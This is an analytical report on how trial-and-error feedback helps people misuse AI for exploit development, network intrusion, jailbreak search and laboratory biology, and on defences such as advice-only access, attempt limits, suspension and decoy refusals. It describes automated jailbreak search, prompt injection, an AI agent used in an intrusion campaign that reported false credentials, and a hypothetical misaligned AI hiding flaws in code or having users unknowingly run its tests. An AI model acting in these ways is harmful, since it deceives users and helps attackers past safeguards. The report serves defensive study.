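Each attempt in this evaluation is a whole working session, during which the model can write, run and correct many tests. A 98% success rate per session therefore doesn't measure how often the model's first draft of an exploit would work. The models have become better at using feedback during a session, but it is unclear whether they have improved as much at working without it.

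*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly how much feedback a session contains. It describes ExploitBench, a collection of 41 past flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The test keeps V8's defences on and allows a model up to 300 turns per session. In each turn, the model can act and see the result. Mythos Preview got V8 to run code of the attacker's choice for 21 of the 41 flaws, and no other model did so for any of them in the same setup. By September, Mythos 5.1 was succeeding in 222 of 410 sessions. In ExploitGym, a separate test with nearly 900 flaws and a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws and Opus 4.6 on 15, with some defences turned off.

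METR, which assessed Mythos 5.1 before its release, found it especially strong on tasks with plenty of clear, objective feedback. It judged the model still below expert level at the research judgement needed when feedback is scarce. METR was looking at AI research, not hacking, but writing an exploit against a copy of the target also provides plenty of feedback.

### What a larger budget buys

An attacker can also improve the same model's results by letting it use more tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular measured how much this helps on hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that success rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling adds about the same amount. For example, going from 25 to 50 million tokens helps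 about as much as going from 5 to 10 million, but uses five times as many extra tokens.

For about 8% of AISI's tasks, the models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. These long runs cost only about $10 each on average, and none reached $60. Older models gained less from the extra budget, so the ability to benefit from a long run seems fairly new.

Token counts include reasoning as well as attempts. A model could spend a million tokens reasoning about one piece of code without running anything, or it could run hundreds of small tests. AISI's curve therefore can't show how much of the gain came from feedback. Irregular instead limited the number of turns, allowing up to 1,000, which is closer to counting attempts. The newer models it tested also kept improving as the limit rose.

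More effort on a single target can eventually stop helping. AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success on difficult tasks falls at first as the budget grows and then rises again, because the extra effort goes into runs where the model has already made a fatal mistake or can't solve the problem. *Patch-to-PoC* also found diminishing returns from repeated runs. The stronger agent reproduced 56 of the 100 kernel flaws in one run and 52 in another, for a total of 63 different flaws. If every flaw had been equally hard, two runs at those rates would have reproduced about 79. A third run on the remaining flaws added one more, and further runs added none.

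An attacker who will accept any flaw in a large program benefits more from a big budget. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for less than $20,000. The run that found the most serious flaw, which had gone unnoticed for 27 years, cost under $50. Nobody could have known in advance which run that would be, so the cost of finding the flaw includes all the other runs. The runs didn't depend on one another, so with enough computers they could all have happened at once.

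### Software that an attacker can copy

Attackers can download Firefox, Linux and many closed-source programs, which Anthropic's researchers also studied offline. They can run all their failed tests on their own computers, where neither the victim nor the software's maker will see them, just as they can guess passwords offline against a stolen file.

The copy may not match the target exactly. Exploits often depend on how the program was built and configured, and Carlini and colleagues say that different settings would probably break the details of some of their exploits. Many systems also randomise where a program's data sits in memory, so an exploit that assumes one arrangement can fail on another. But an attacker could test an exploit against several random arrangements before using it, as ExploitBench does when it checks exploits.

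Rehearsal matters because, as Cheng and colleagues point out, a real attacker may get only one attempt. The publicly known exploits for one of the V8 flaws worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. An attacker with an exploit like that no longer needs feedback from the victim's computer.

Slowing an attacker's trial and error can still help when owners are already installing a fix. After a software maker publishes a fix, anyone can study it to find the flaw, and computers stay exposed until their owners install it. Carlini and colleagues say that turning a published fix into an exploit used to take a skilled researcher days to weeks. In one of their examples, Mythos Preview did it in less than a day for under $2,000. If slower trial and error made this take weeks again, more owners would have installed the fix by the time the exploit worked.

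### Networks that an attacker can only probe

An attacker can't download a company's internal network to study it beforehand. When he first gets into one computer, he doesn't know which other machines exist, what software they run, or which passwords give access to them. He finds out by probing, and each result affects what he can try next. He can't plan the whole attack in advance because later steps may depend on passwords he hasn't found yet.

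AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to test AI models on network attacks. The attacker starts with a foothold and needs 32 steps to take over the whole network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The later Mythos version also completed a second network, based on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts.

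AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens also brought gains of up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Newer models completed more steps on the same budget. With 10 million tokens, the average rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

An attacker is far more likely to get through all 32 steps if they can see when a step fails and try it again. Without seeing any results, they wouldn't know what to type at most of the steps.

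AISI's networks had no active defenders, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. On a real network, an attacker can still learn by probing, but a failed attempt can alert someone who then shuts the attacker out. AISI says its results can't show whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system.

Trial and error on a live system can also be very fast. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026), four older models each attacked a deliberately vulnerable server 100 times. In successful runs, they first broke in at around the fourth to sixth command, about 15 to 30 seconds after starting. A real company would take much longer to break into, but an AI with direct access could still try something new every few seconds.

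In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted a campaign by GTG-1002, its name for a group it believed the Chinese state was sponsoring. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, including scanning networks, testing passwords and sorting through stolen data, while people made a few important decisions. At its busiest, the AI made several requests a second. It also sometimes reported finding passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. These are Anthropic's own figures, but they describe a campaign that relied on an AI with tools and ran faster than a few people could have typed commands.

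### What a skilled relay restores

When the target software can be copied, limiting an AI to giving advice stops it from running its own tests. It can still read any code that a user pastes in, suggest where the flaw might be, and write a test for the user to run. A skilled user with a test machine can then make up for most of the restriction by running the test and reporting the result. Error messages are text, so the user can copy them exactly and give the AI almost the same information it would have got by running the test itself.

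An attacker who runs each test by hand and reports the result to the model mainly loses time. The 300 turns that ExploitBench allows would take 25 hours at five minutes per turn, 100 hours at 20 minutes, and about ten months at one turn per day. A determined criminal could put in 100 hours, but a software update might fix the flaw before he finished. He could save time by asking the model for several tests at once, and if the provider allows automated access, a short script could run every test and return the results without him.

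Unskilled users lose more when the AI can only give advice. Carlini and colleagues describe Anthropic engineers with no formal security training who asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning. With an advice-only version, they would have had to set up the target program, run each test correctly, and notice when a failure came from their setup and not from the exploit. They might have managed this with the AI's help, but they would have had to do the work themselves instead of leaving it to run overnight.

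Relaying messages by hand limits trial and error more on a live network, and a test machine makes up for less of the loss. The relay can rehearse the first break-in if the victim uses a product that he can buy or download. His test machine won't have the victim's layout or passwords, so he has to carry out the rest on the real network, typing in each command and pasting back the result. Five commands that took Erdem's models less than half a minute would take 25 minutes at five minutes each, giving defenders longer to notice an intruder.

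However, human hackers have always worked at roughly this speed. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for The Last Ones (an earlier estimate was 14). A less skilled person with a very good adviser might take several times as long and still finish within a couple of weeks, if nobody noticed. Restricting the AI to giving advice would limit the number of victims more than the speed of each intrusion. An attacker with direct access can run 30 intrusions at once by starting 30 agents, but with an advice-only AI he would need many more people, or a script that carried out the AI's commands.

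Exploit development would be much harder for a misaligned AI that could only give advice, because a user would have to run the tests without realising what they were for. Most people would find it strange to crash a browser deliberately dozens of times, though a professional security tester would not. The test agents that reached real systems in 2026 could run commands themselves. An AI without that ability might have more success hiding a flaw in code that a trusting user had asked for, since it wouldn't need to see any results.

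## Automated search for jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. Developers usually add classifiers, smaller AI systems that block harmful requests and answers, so an attacker often has to get past those too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the safeguards on the company's Claude Fable 5 model. It distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one harmful behaviour, from universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of them.

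To search for a jailbreak, an attacker submits an input, sees whether the model refuses, then revises the input and tries again. He can automate this by having a second AI model write the revisions. If each round takes ten seconds, he can make 360 attempts an hour while doing something else.

### The model's reply as feedback

Someone searching for a jailbreak can test each attempt on the target model itself and use its reply as feedback. They don't need a copy of the target program to test on, as an exploit writer does, and they don't have to probe a victim's machines, as a network intruder does. Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *D-Judge* that the reply is the only information an automated search gets about its progress.

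Removing the model's tools therefore doesn't slow the search. Limiting an AI to giving advice keeps it from seeing what its outputs lead to, but here the attacker is the one who needs to see results. A chatbot that can only write text shows him those results within seconds, as fast as an agent with full internet access would.

Network access does help when an AI is searching for jailbreaks in another system. A misaligned AI with network access could test prompts on another company's chatbot and revise them by itself. Without it, the AI would need a person to paste its drafts into the chatbot and bring back the replies, and most people would ask why.

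A malicious user would pass the messages along willingly, and a short script could do it for him at nearly full speed.

### Fixed and revised attacks

The clearest recent comparison of attackers who see the results of their attempts with attackers who don't comes from prompt injection, a related problem. The attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as a web page, so that the agent follows them instead of its user. Unlike in a jailbreak, the user isn't the attacker, but the attacker still has to get an input past a defence.

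In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven existing defences against attacks written in advance and attacks that a program revised after seeing how the agent behaved. On one small model, the most successful fixed attack against each defence worked 21.7% of the time on average, and the most successful revised attack 41.8%. Some defences that had stopped nearly all the fixed attacks failed up to half the time against revised ones. On a second model, the gap between the two averages was smaller, at 11.5 percentage points.

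These figures probably overstate the benefit of revising. The team ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases. Running the revised attacks on all of them would have cost too much, so the team used only 40, chosen because they were vulnerable. Seeing results also doesn't guarantee that an attacker will succeed. The team trained a new defence against a simulated attacker that kept varying its approach, and this defence kept the success rate of every revised attack below 10%.

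More tries can help an attack a great deal or not at all. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports how often several attacks succeeded on one try and within a limit on queries. With one filter in place, the most successful attack on one model succeeded 25% of the time on one try and 60% within the limit. Another attack's success rate stayed at 0% however many queries it used.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) found that automated attacks that succeeded against three recent Claude models usually did so within the first one or two revisions, and that further revisions added little.

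Both findings can be true because they compare different amounts of feedback. He and Wang's team compared no feedback with some, while Franco's result compares a little feedback with a lot. One refusal may be enough to show an attacker what to change in a prompt. If several revised prompts also fail, the obstacle is probably something the attacker can't change, and more attempts won't help.

An experiment by Gong and colleagues provides similar evidence. Their defence rewords a model's replies without changing the meaning, so that the attacker's automatic scorer gives inaccurate scores for the attack's progress. Rewording only the first reply substantially reduced one search's success. If the early replies matter most, an attacker limited to 50 attempts still gets nearly all the useful feedback.

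### How long the search takes experts

Finding a universal jailbreak for a well-defended system can take much longer than getting around a single refusal. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. AISI's experts looked for a universal jailbreak in each for questions about biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. Finding one took 10 minutes on the older system and more than seven hours on the newer one, roughly 40 times as long.

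The two times measure somewhat different work, because the experts found and applied an already public weakness in the older system but had to develop their own jailbreak for the newer one. Part of the increase therefore comes from not having a public weakness to use, and we can't tell how long the older system would have taken without one. Seven hours is only about one working day for an expert, though AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

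AISI had by then found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. Safeguards had improved unevenly. Some recent systems could still be broken with basic, publicly available jailbreaks, and it was often much easier to bypass safeguards on questions outside biology. More capable models were hardly any harder to break, because safeguard strength depended mostly on how much effort the developer had put in.

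Fable 5 may be an exception to AISI's finding about every system. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that its own staff, the US government, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic says this was still true at the end of June 2026, but it thinks making any model fully resistant is probably impossible.

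Expert hours may also become a less useful measure. In February 2026 AISI announced that it had automated the search for universal jailbreaks of the best-defended systems. An attacker with such a tool would need computing time and access to the model more than expert labor.

### Denying the attacker feedback

For jailbreaks, feedback denial has to target the user. The provider can limit the user's attempts, suspend their account, make refusals less informative, and review their conversations as a group.

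**Attempt limits** work well for passwords partly because honest people rarely enter 100 wrong ones in a row. Refusals are weaker evidence of bad intent. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so a programmer fixing ordinary code might get several refusals in an afternoon. A limit low enough to deny an attacker the most useful early replies would also lock out that programmer.

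An attacker can also take what he has learned to another account, because every account reaches the same model. Suppose his search will produce 300 refusals, and the provider allows ten refusals per account each day. He would need 30 days with one account but could finish in a day with 30, even if every revision depends on the previous reply, because he can use up one account and continue on the next.

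**Suspension** puts an attacker's account at risk with each failed attempt. If each refusal carried a 5% chance of suspension, he would have only a 13% chance of keeping his original account through 40 refusals, but he would lose just two accounts on average. Losing two accounts would hinder him seriously if opening a new one required a passport check, but hardly at all if it required only an email address.

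Even a refusal that gives no reason tells the attacker that his attempt failed. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, argue that ordinary refusals help an automated search improve its weak first attempts. Their defence replaces refusals with decoys, answers that look like a successful jailbreak but contain nothing harmful. The search program counts the decoy as a success and stops.

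The tests covered six models, four search methods and four sets of harmful requests. The table gives the success rates on one request set for a simpler search method and the strongest one.

| Model | Simpler search, without and with decoys | Strongest search, without and with decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57% → 3% | 100% → 52% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1% → 0% | 86% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 46% → 4% | 99% → 64% |
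| GPT-OSS-20B | 58% → 1% | 100% → 9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4% → 0% | 77% → 13% |
| GPT-5-mini | 1% → 0% | 54% → 29% |

The decoys nearly eliminated the simpler search, but the strongest one often still succeeded on a third or more of the requests. Combining the decoys with a filter on the model's outputs worked better. On GPT-4.1-mini, the combination limited the strongest search to a success rate of 2% or less on all four sets. A decoy may end the search after a single detection, while a defence that only refuses has to catch every attempt.

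Decoys work because the search program can't reliably recognise a successful jailbreak. A chemist may immediately recognise a chemistry decoy as fake, but a novice may not find out until he tries to use it. Zhao and colleagues also left the search programs at their original settings, which hadn't been adjusted to look for decoys. An attacker who knows about the defence could add a better check, so it would probably offer less protection against him.

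Misleading users also has a drawback when some of them are innocent. According to *Grounded*, a newsletter post about the launch of Fable 5, the model originally gave weaker answers to some requests about developing advanced language models, without telling the user. Developers discovered this within hours of the release and were furious. Anthropic apologised within two days and promised to make every such switch visible. Under its separate restrictions on biology and hacking, the company already told users when it passed their request to an older model. Such a notice tells an honest user what happened, but it also immediately confirms to an attacker that his attempt failed.

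**Review across sessions** can reveal a search whose individual conversations look harmless. It often happens after the attacker already has an answer, but it can expose the attacker's other accounts and help the provider block the next attempt. Defenders can also learn from failed attempts. *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (2025) tested a defence that updates itself as attempts come in. The model's replies stayed close to refusals as the search continued, while under a fixed defence they slowly drifted away from refusals.

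### Reusing a jailbreak

All these measures target the person searching for a jailbreak. But anyone who finds one can publish it, and someone who copies it may need only one attempt, which leaves the provider no run of refusals to count. AISI's experts spent 10 minutes on the older system, which gives some idea of how little work remains when a weakness is already public.

Anthropic has drafted a severity scale that scores finding a jailbreak and using it separately. The discoverability score is highest if the jailbreak is already public, and lowest if finding it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted person reports it and keeps it secret. The other score covers how much effort and skill someone needs to turn a known jailbreak into an attack. A jailbreak that works on the first or second try rates as more serious than one that takes many retries.

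The provider's main defence against reuse is to fix the weakness quickly. Amazon researchers reported a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. In June 2026, Anthropic responded by training a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The fix took a couple of weeks, and the new classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic says the technique had exposed only routine defensive work, which weaker models could also do.

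When a developer releases a model's weights openly, an attacker can run the model on his own computers, with no attempt limit, no account to lose and nobody reviewing his conversations. He can test attacks on an exact copy of his target, and the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. The attacker may not even need to search, since AISI notes that basic techniques can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals. What he learns might also help him attack a closed model, to the extent that the two models respond alike.

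Safeguards on a closed model therefore restrict access to an ability only until an open model has it too. AISI's report puts the gap between the best closed and open models at four to eight months. It argues that even this delay helps, because it gives hospitals, software companies and governments time to prepare.

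## Debugging laboratory protocols

Someone growing cells in a laboratory may wait days to find out whether an attempt worked, while someone searching for a jailbreak sees each result within seconds. If the cells fail to grow, the biologist may not be able to tell why. Biologists write their procedures as step-by-step instructions called protocols, but two people can follow the same protocol and get different results.

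Scientists often have to adapt the protocols they find in papers, partly because instructions that work with one machine, supplier or type of cell may not work with another. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for AI models built from 149 changes that scientists made to published protocols during real experiments. A good change has to fit the scientist's earlier choices and the steps that come later, so a fix for one step can cause a failure in another.

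Another reason is tacit skill, which people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera's essay on AI and biological weapons, gives the example of pipetting, which means moving small, exact amounts of liquid. The result depends on the angle of the tip, the thickness of the liquid, the speed of the hand and the humidity of the room. Students sometimes try more than 50 times before they get it right. Olvera compares biology to plumbing or surgery, because people learn it by watching someone experienced and then failing repeatedly under supervision.

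A failed attempt uses up time and materials, but it also builds the person's manual skill, so their tenth attempt will probably go better than their first even if they haven't changed the plan.

### How long an attempt takes

Each attempt goes through five stages. The times below are rough estimates and vary a lot between experiments.

| Stage | What happens | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The person chooses a protocol and materials | Minutes to days |
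| Execution | They carry out the steps by hand | Hours |
| Wait | Cells grow or a reaction runs | Hours to weeks |
| Reading | They measure or look at the result | Minutes to a day |
| Diagnosis | They work out what went wrong and what to change | Minutes to days |

Even a basic procedure can be slow. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes beginners at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US trying to get harmless bacteria to make a protein. One attempt took about three days, and each of the first two days usually ended with an overnight wait.

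An AI adviser can shorten planning and diagnosis, but it can't make cells grow faster. It also learns less from a failed experiment than it would from a software error message. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduces 100 test tasks, notes that ordinary laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. When nothing grows in a dish, the cause could be any of several steps over the previous week.

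Passing messages through a person adds little delay because the rest of the loop is so slow. Suppose each attempt takes three days, and the person spends 20 minutes telling the AI what happened and reading its reply. That adds less than 0.5% to the loop time. Over fifty attempts, the messages would add about 17 hours to 150 days of work. In the earlier example of one-minute corrections, the same 20 minutes made the work 20 times slower.

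Anyone who asks a chatbot for help with an experiment already carries out its advice and reports the results back to it. Limiting the AI to giving advice would therefore do very little to hinder someone who wants to misuse it for biology, because advice is most of what they get from it today.

A user whose AI had no web search or biology software would lose some help with computer work, because he would have to run the searches and the software himself and paste in the results. AISI reports that AI agents with these tools might cut the time needed to design plasmids, small rings of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering, from weeks to days. The agents it tested still struggled to complete a whole design without help.

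### An AI connected to a robotic laboratory

An advice-only channel would also rule out connecting an AI directly to an automated laboratory, where robots handle the materials and send back the measurements. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* describes a recent case in which OpenAI connected GPT-5 to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks' robotic laboratory in Boston. They wanted to find a cheaper way of making proteins without living cells, using a mixture that contains the cells' protein-making machinery.

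GPT-5 wrote each set of experiments as a digital file. Software checked that the experiments made scientific sense and that robots could carry them out. The robots then mixed the ingredients, measured the results and sent the data back to GPT-5, which designed the next set. In running the experiments, people mostly prepared, loaded and unloaded materials.

The system tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds over six months. Making a test protein cost $422 per gram, 40% below the previous best published result of $698, and the yield was 27% higher.

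It's hard to say how much of this gain came from the AI. In *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, Buntz (2026) points out that people chose the problem and set the limits of the search. The biggest improvement came when the team gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools, and the paper describing the record it was trying to beat, but Ginkgo's staff switched to better DNA and a better cell extract at the same time.

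The loop was also slow, at about a month per round, but the system made up for this by testing around 6,000 mixtures each time. If GPT-5 had only been able to give advice, a person could have carried six design files to the laboratory and brought back six sets of data. At a day each way, that would have added 12 days to a six-month project.

A person working between the AI and the robots could check each design before it was run. This could matter a good deal if the AI were misaligned, since an honest scientist might ask why a design included something the project didn't need. A malicious user would pass the design on, so any check would have to come from the laboratory.

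The delay would matter more if automated laboratories became much faster. If a round took an hour, a person who relayed designs and results only once a day would make the work 24 times slower. But the robots' manual skill may help a malicious user more than their speed, because he lacks that skill himself. An AI that only gives advice could still help him if he had access to an automated laboratory and sent in the designs himself.

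### The Active Site trial

The best evidence on what chat assistance adds at the laboratory bench comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial by the research nonprofit Active Site. In the trial, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks to complete five tasks. Of these, 76 could use only the internet, including YouTube, and 77 could also use AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

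Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory and could make unlimited attempts, but nobody taught them techniques, gave them protocols or told them which materials to use. The AI models had no control over the equipment, so their only information about the experiments came from participants' messages and photos. The companies' safety filters were off.

Three of the tasks formed a core sequence that stood in for building a virus from its genetic code. Participants had to keep human cells alive over several generations, assemble pieces of DNA, and use cells to produce a harmless virus that can't reproduce by itself.

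| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |

The last row reflects only four people with AI and five without, so it doesn't show that the AI did any harm, but it does make a very large benefit unlikely. Before the results came out, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted 27% with AI and 12% without.

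With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The researchers calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence. After seeing the results, they therefore designed an extra analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with about an 85% chance of some benefit. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so a small loss was also possible.

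AI had its clearest effect on the task of growing cells, where people with AI succeeded about six days earlier and in fewer attempts. Hong and colleagues found no clear difference in time or number of attempts for the other tasks or for the core sequence. They also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps. A larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI completed every step except the final one in assembling DNA.

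Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show how to hold a flask or what healthy cells look like, which is hard to explain in text. The AI group didn't make full use of the models, since 40% of its members never uploaded an image. By the end, the group also rated AI as less helpful than it had in the second week, while the internet-only group had become more inclined to believe that AI would have helped.

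These findings are about mid-2025 models, such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks of the trial. The companies have since released several generations of models, and nobody has published a comparable trial with them.

### Wrong advice

The DNA task could support the view that the result proves laboratory work depends on skilled hands. Participants first had to pick the right pieces of DNA from a list, which they could do entirely on a computer, and then assemble them at the bench. In the AI group, 56 people appeared to have picked correctly, but only 12 of them went on to succeed, so most seemed to have failed because of their technique.

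Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND later reviewed the participants' notebooks and AI conversations. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that many of the 56 ordered the right pieces along with others, then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 people who ordered anything used the wrong pieces, and another four used the wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

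Better technique would not have helped the other 31, because their last plans were based on mistakes. These mistakes weren't obvious from the lab results, either. A beginner who gets no result after several days of careful work may well blame his pipetting and repeat the same wrong plan.

The 41% may overstate the participants' technique, since those who chose correctly may also have been more capable at the bench. Even with a workable plan, 17 of the 29 failed. Both wrong advice and weak technique seem to have held people back. Wrong advice is probably becoming less of a problem, because Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

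### Evidence from smaller and on-computer studies

The Los Alamos study had only ten participants, all laboratory employees with no experience of this kind of work. Five used OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five used only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five with AI completed the procedure, compared with one of the five without it. Those who failed could try again, and one more person in each group succeeded. Romero-Severson and colleagues report final totals of four of five with AI and three of five without, but their counts for the two attempts add up to two of five without AI.

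These results suggest that AI may help, but a single person changes the rate by 20 percentage points. Experts also stepped in when participants got stuck, so the study doesn't show how far people would have got by themselves. In an early version of the study, participants could talk to a chatbot and show it video, but it often told them to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. The o1 model mostly avoided this mistake, although its long answers slowed some people down.

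AI has made a much bigger difference in studies where people only answer questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices worked on biology problems at a computer for up to 13 hours. Those with AI were about 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9). The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets that experts had answered.

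The comparison with experts is imperfect because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't use AI. Also, only ten novices gave the written and multiple-choice answers, each answering many questions, while another 47 people did the programming tasks. The AI models often scored higher by themselves than the novices using them, so the novices sometimes failed to ask for the right thing or changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

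The models in this study came from the same period as those in the Active Site trial, so better models can't explain why the gain was fourfold here and 1.4-fold in the trial. This study also measured accuracy, whereas the trial measured success at a task. But participants in the laboratory had to carry out an AI's correct answer, which participants at a computer could submit unchanged.

AISI's troubleshooting results also measure written answers, not how many failed experiments were rescued. AISI reports that the best AI systems are up to 90% better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. It gave models and PhD-level experts written questions about common problems, and AI judges graded the models' answers. The experts scored 44% on the biology questions, so a score almost 90% higher would be a little over 80%. In mid-2025, models also outscored experts for the first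 time on questions with photos, such as a picture of a contaminated dish.

These scores are impressive, but each question includes a description or photo of the problem. In a real laboratory, a novice has to notice the problem first and then describe it well enough for the AI to recognise it.

AISI also reports that novices in its internal studies in real laboratories succeeded at hard tasks with an AI's help, and that those who used the AI more were more likely to succeed. It gives no figures for this and doesn't say how novices without AI did. In Hong and colleagues' cell-growing task, heavy users of AI did no better than light users. AISI did publish a figure for a written planning task, in which novices with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with novices who had only the internet.

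Professional scientists seem to have a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* covers a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

### Better plans and better diagnoses

Good advice from an AI can make a protocol more likely to work on the first attempt, and it can help a person learn more from each failure. These two effects can save similar amounts of time, but only the second depends on the AI receiving the results.

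Suppose a beginner's plan contains eight mistakes, any one of which makes it fail. Each attempt takes a week, and he needs two failed attempts to find each mistake. He will fail 16 times and succeed in week 17. An adviser could help him start with only four mistakes, find a mistake after every failure, or both.

| | Two failures to find each mistake | One failure to find each mistake |
|---|---|---|
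| Plan with eight mistakes | 17 weeks | 9 weeks |
| Plan with four mistakes | 9 weeks | 5 weeks |

If the AI received no results from any attempt, it could still improve the first plan and save him eight weeks. Reporting results to it would save four more. Withholding all feedback would therefore still leave two-thirds of the benefit in this example. An AI-designed molecule that worked on the first try would save even more rounds.

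Neither bench study can properly separate the effect of better initial instructions from the effect of better corrections. In the Active Site trial, the people who grew cells in fewer attempts may have had either. At Los Alamos, most of the difference appeared on the first attempt, which suggests better instructions, but that was a difference of two people.

Diagnosis consists of explaining the last result and choosing what to try next, and current AI models seem better at the first. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 points in real research projects where a laboratory had to decide on its next experiment. The agents interpreted the earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria.

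This may understate what the models can do, because the scoring counts only the laboratory's actual decision as correct, and a different choice might have worked as well. The test is also small, and it comes from Gamow Labs, the company where the three work. But when each experiment takes a week, a bad choice wastes far more time than it would for a software agent, which can run a pointless test and move on a minute later.

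Reilly and colleagues also found that a one-sentence hint was enough to show that the models had the relevant knowledge. An experienced biologist could often supply such a hint, but a novice probably couldn't.

### Novices or experts

On one reading of the Active Site trial, the physical side of biology is a barrier that text can do little to lower. Nearly 95% of the people with AI failed to complete the core sequence, even with a fully equipped laboratory, no safety filters and eight weeks to try. A real attacker would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory. If Olvera is right that people acquire these skills through years of supervised failure, a better chatbot would remove little of the difficulty.

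The results for growing cells count against a strong version of this view. Growing cells requires sterile technique and the ability to recognize healthy cells, which people usually learn from a mentor, yet 55% of the novices without AI succeeded. Hong and colleagues say this challenges the assumption that tacit skill is what makes the task hard. The novices also had only eight weeks, and a determined person might spend much longer.

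The other interpretation is that novices were the wrong people to study. Someone who knows biology well can recognise bad advice and ask precise questions, and already has the manual skill for lab work. Such a person may lack only one piece of knowledge, which an AI could supply.

Suppose a project succeeds only if all five of its steps do. A novice has a 50% chance of completing each of the first four steps and a 10% chance of completing the fifth, so his overall chance is about 0.6%. An expert has a 95% chance on each of the first four and the same 10% on the fifth, so his overall chance is about 8%. If AI advice raises the chance of completing the fifth step to 90% for both of them, the novice's overall chance rises to about 6% and the expert's to about 73%. The advice makes each of them nine times as likely to succeed, but the novice will still probably fail.

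People with scientific training have been involved in bioterrorism before. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees in biology and chemistry, and a senior US biodefence researcher probably carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001. Experts would also tend to benefit from a new model earlier than novices. If evaluators wait for novices to succeed in a trial, the warning could therefore come very late.

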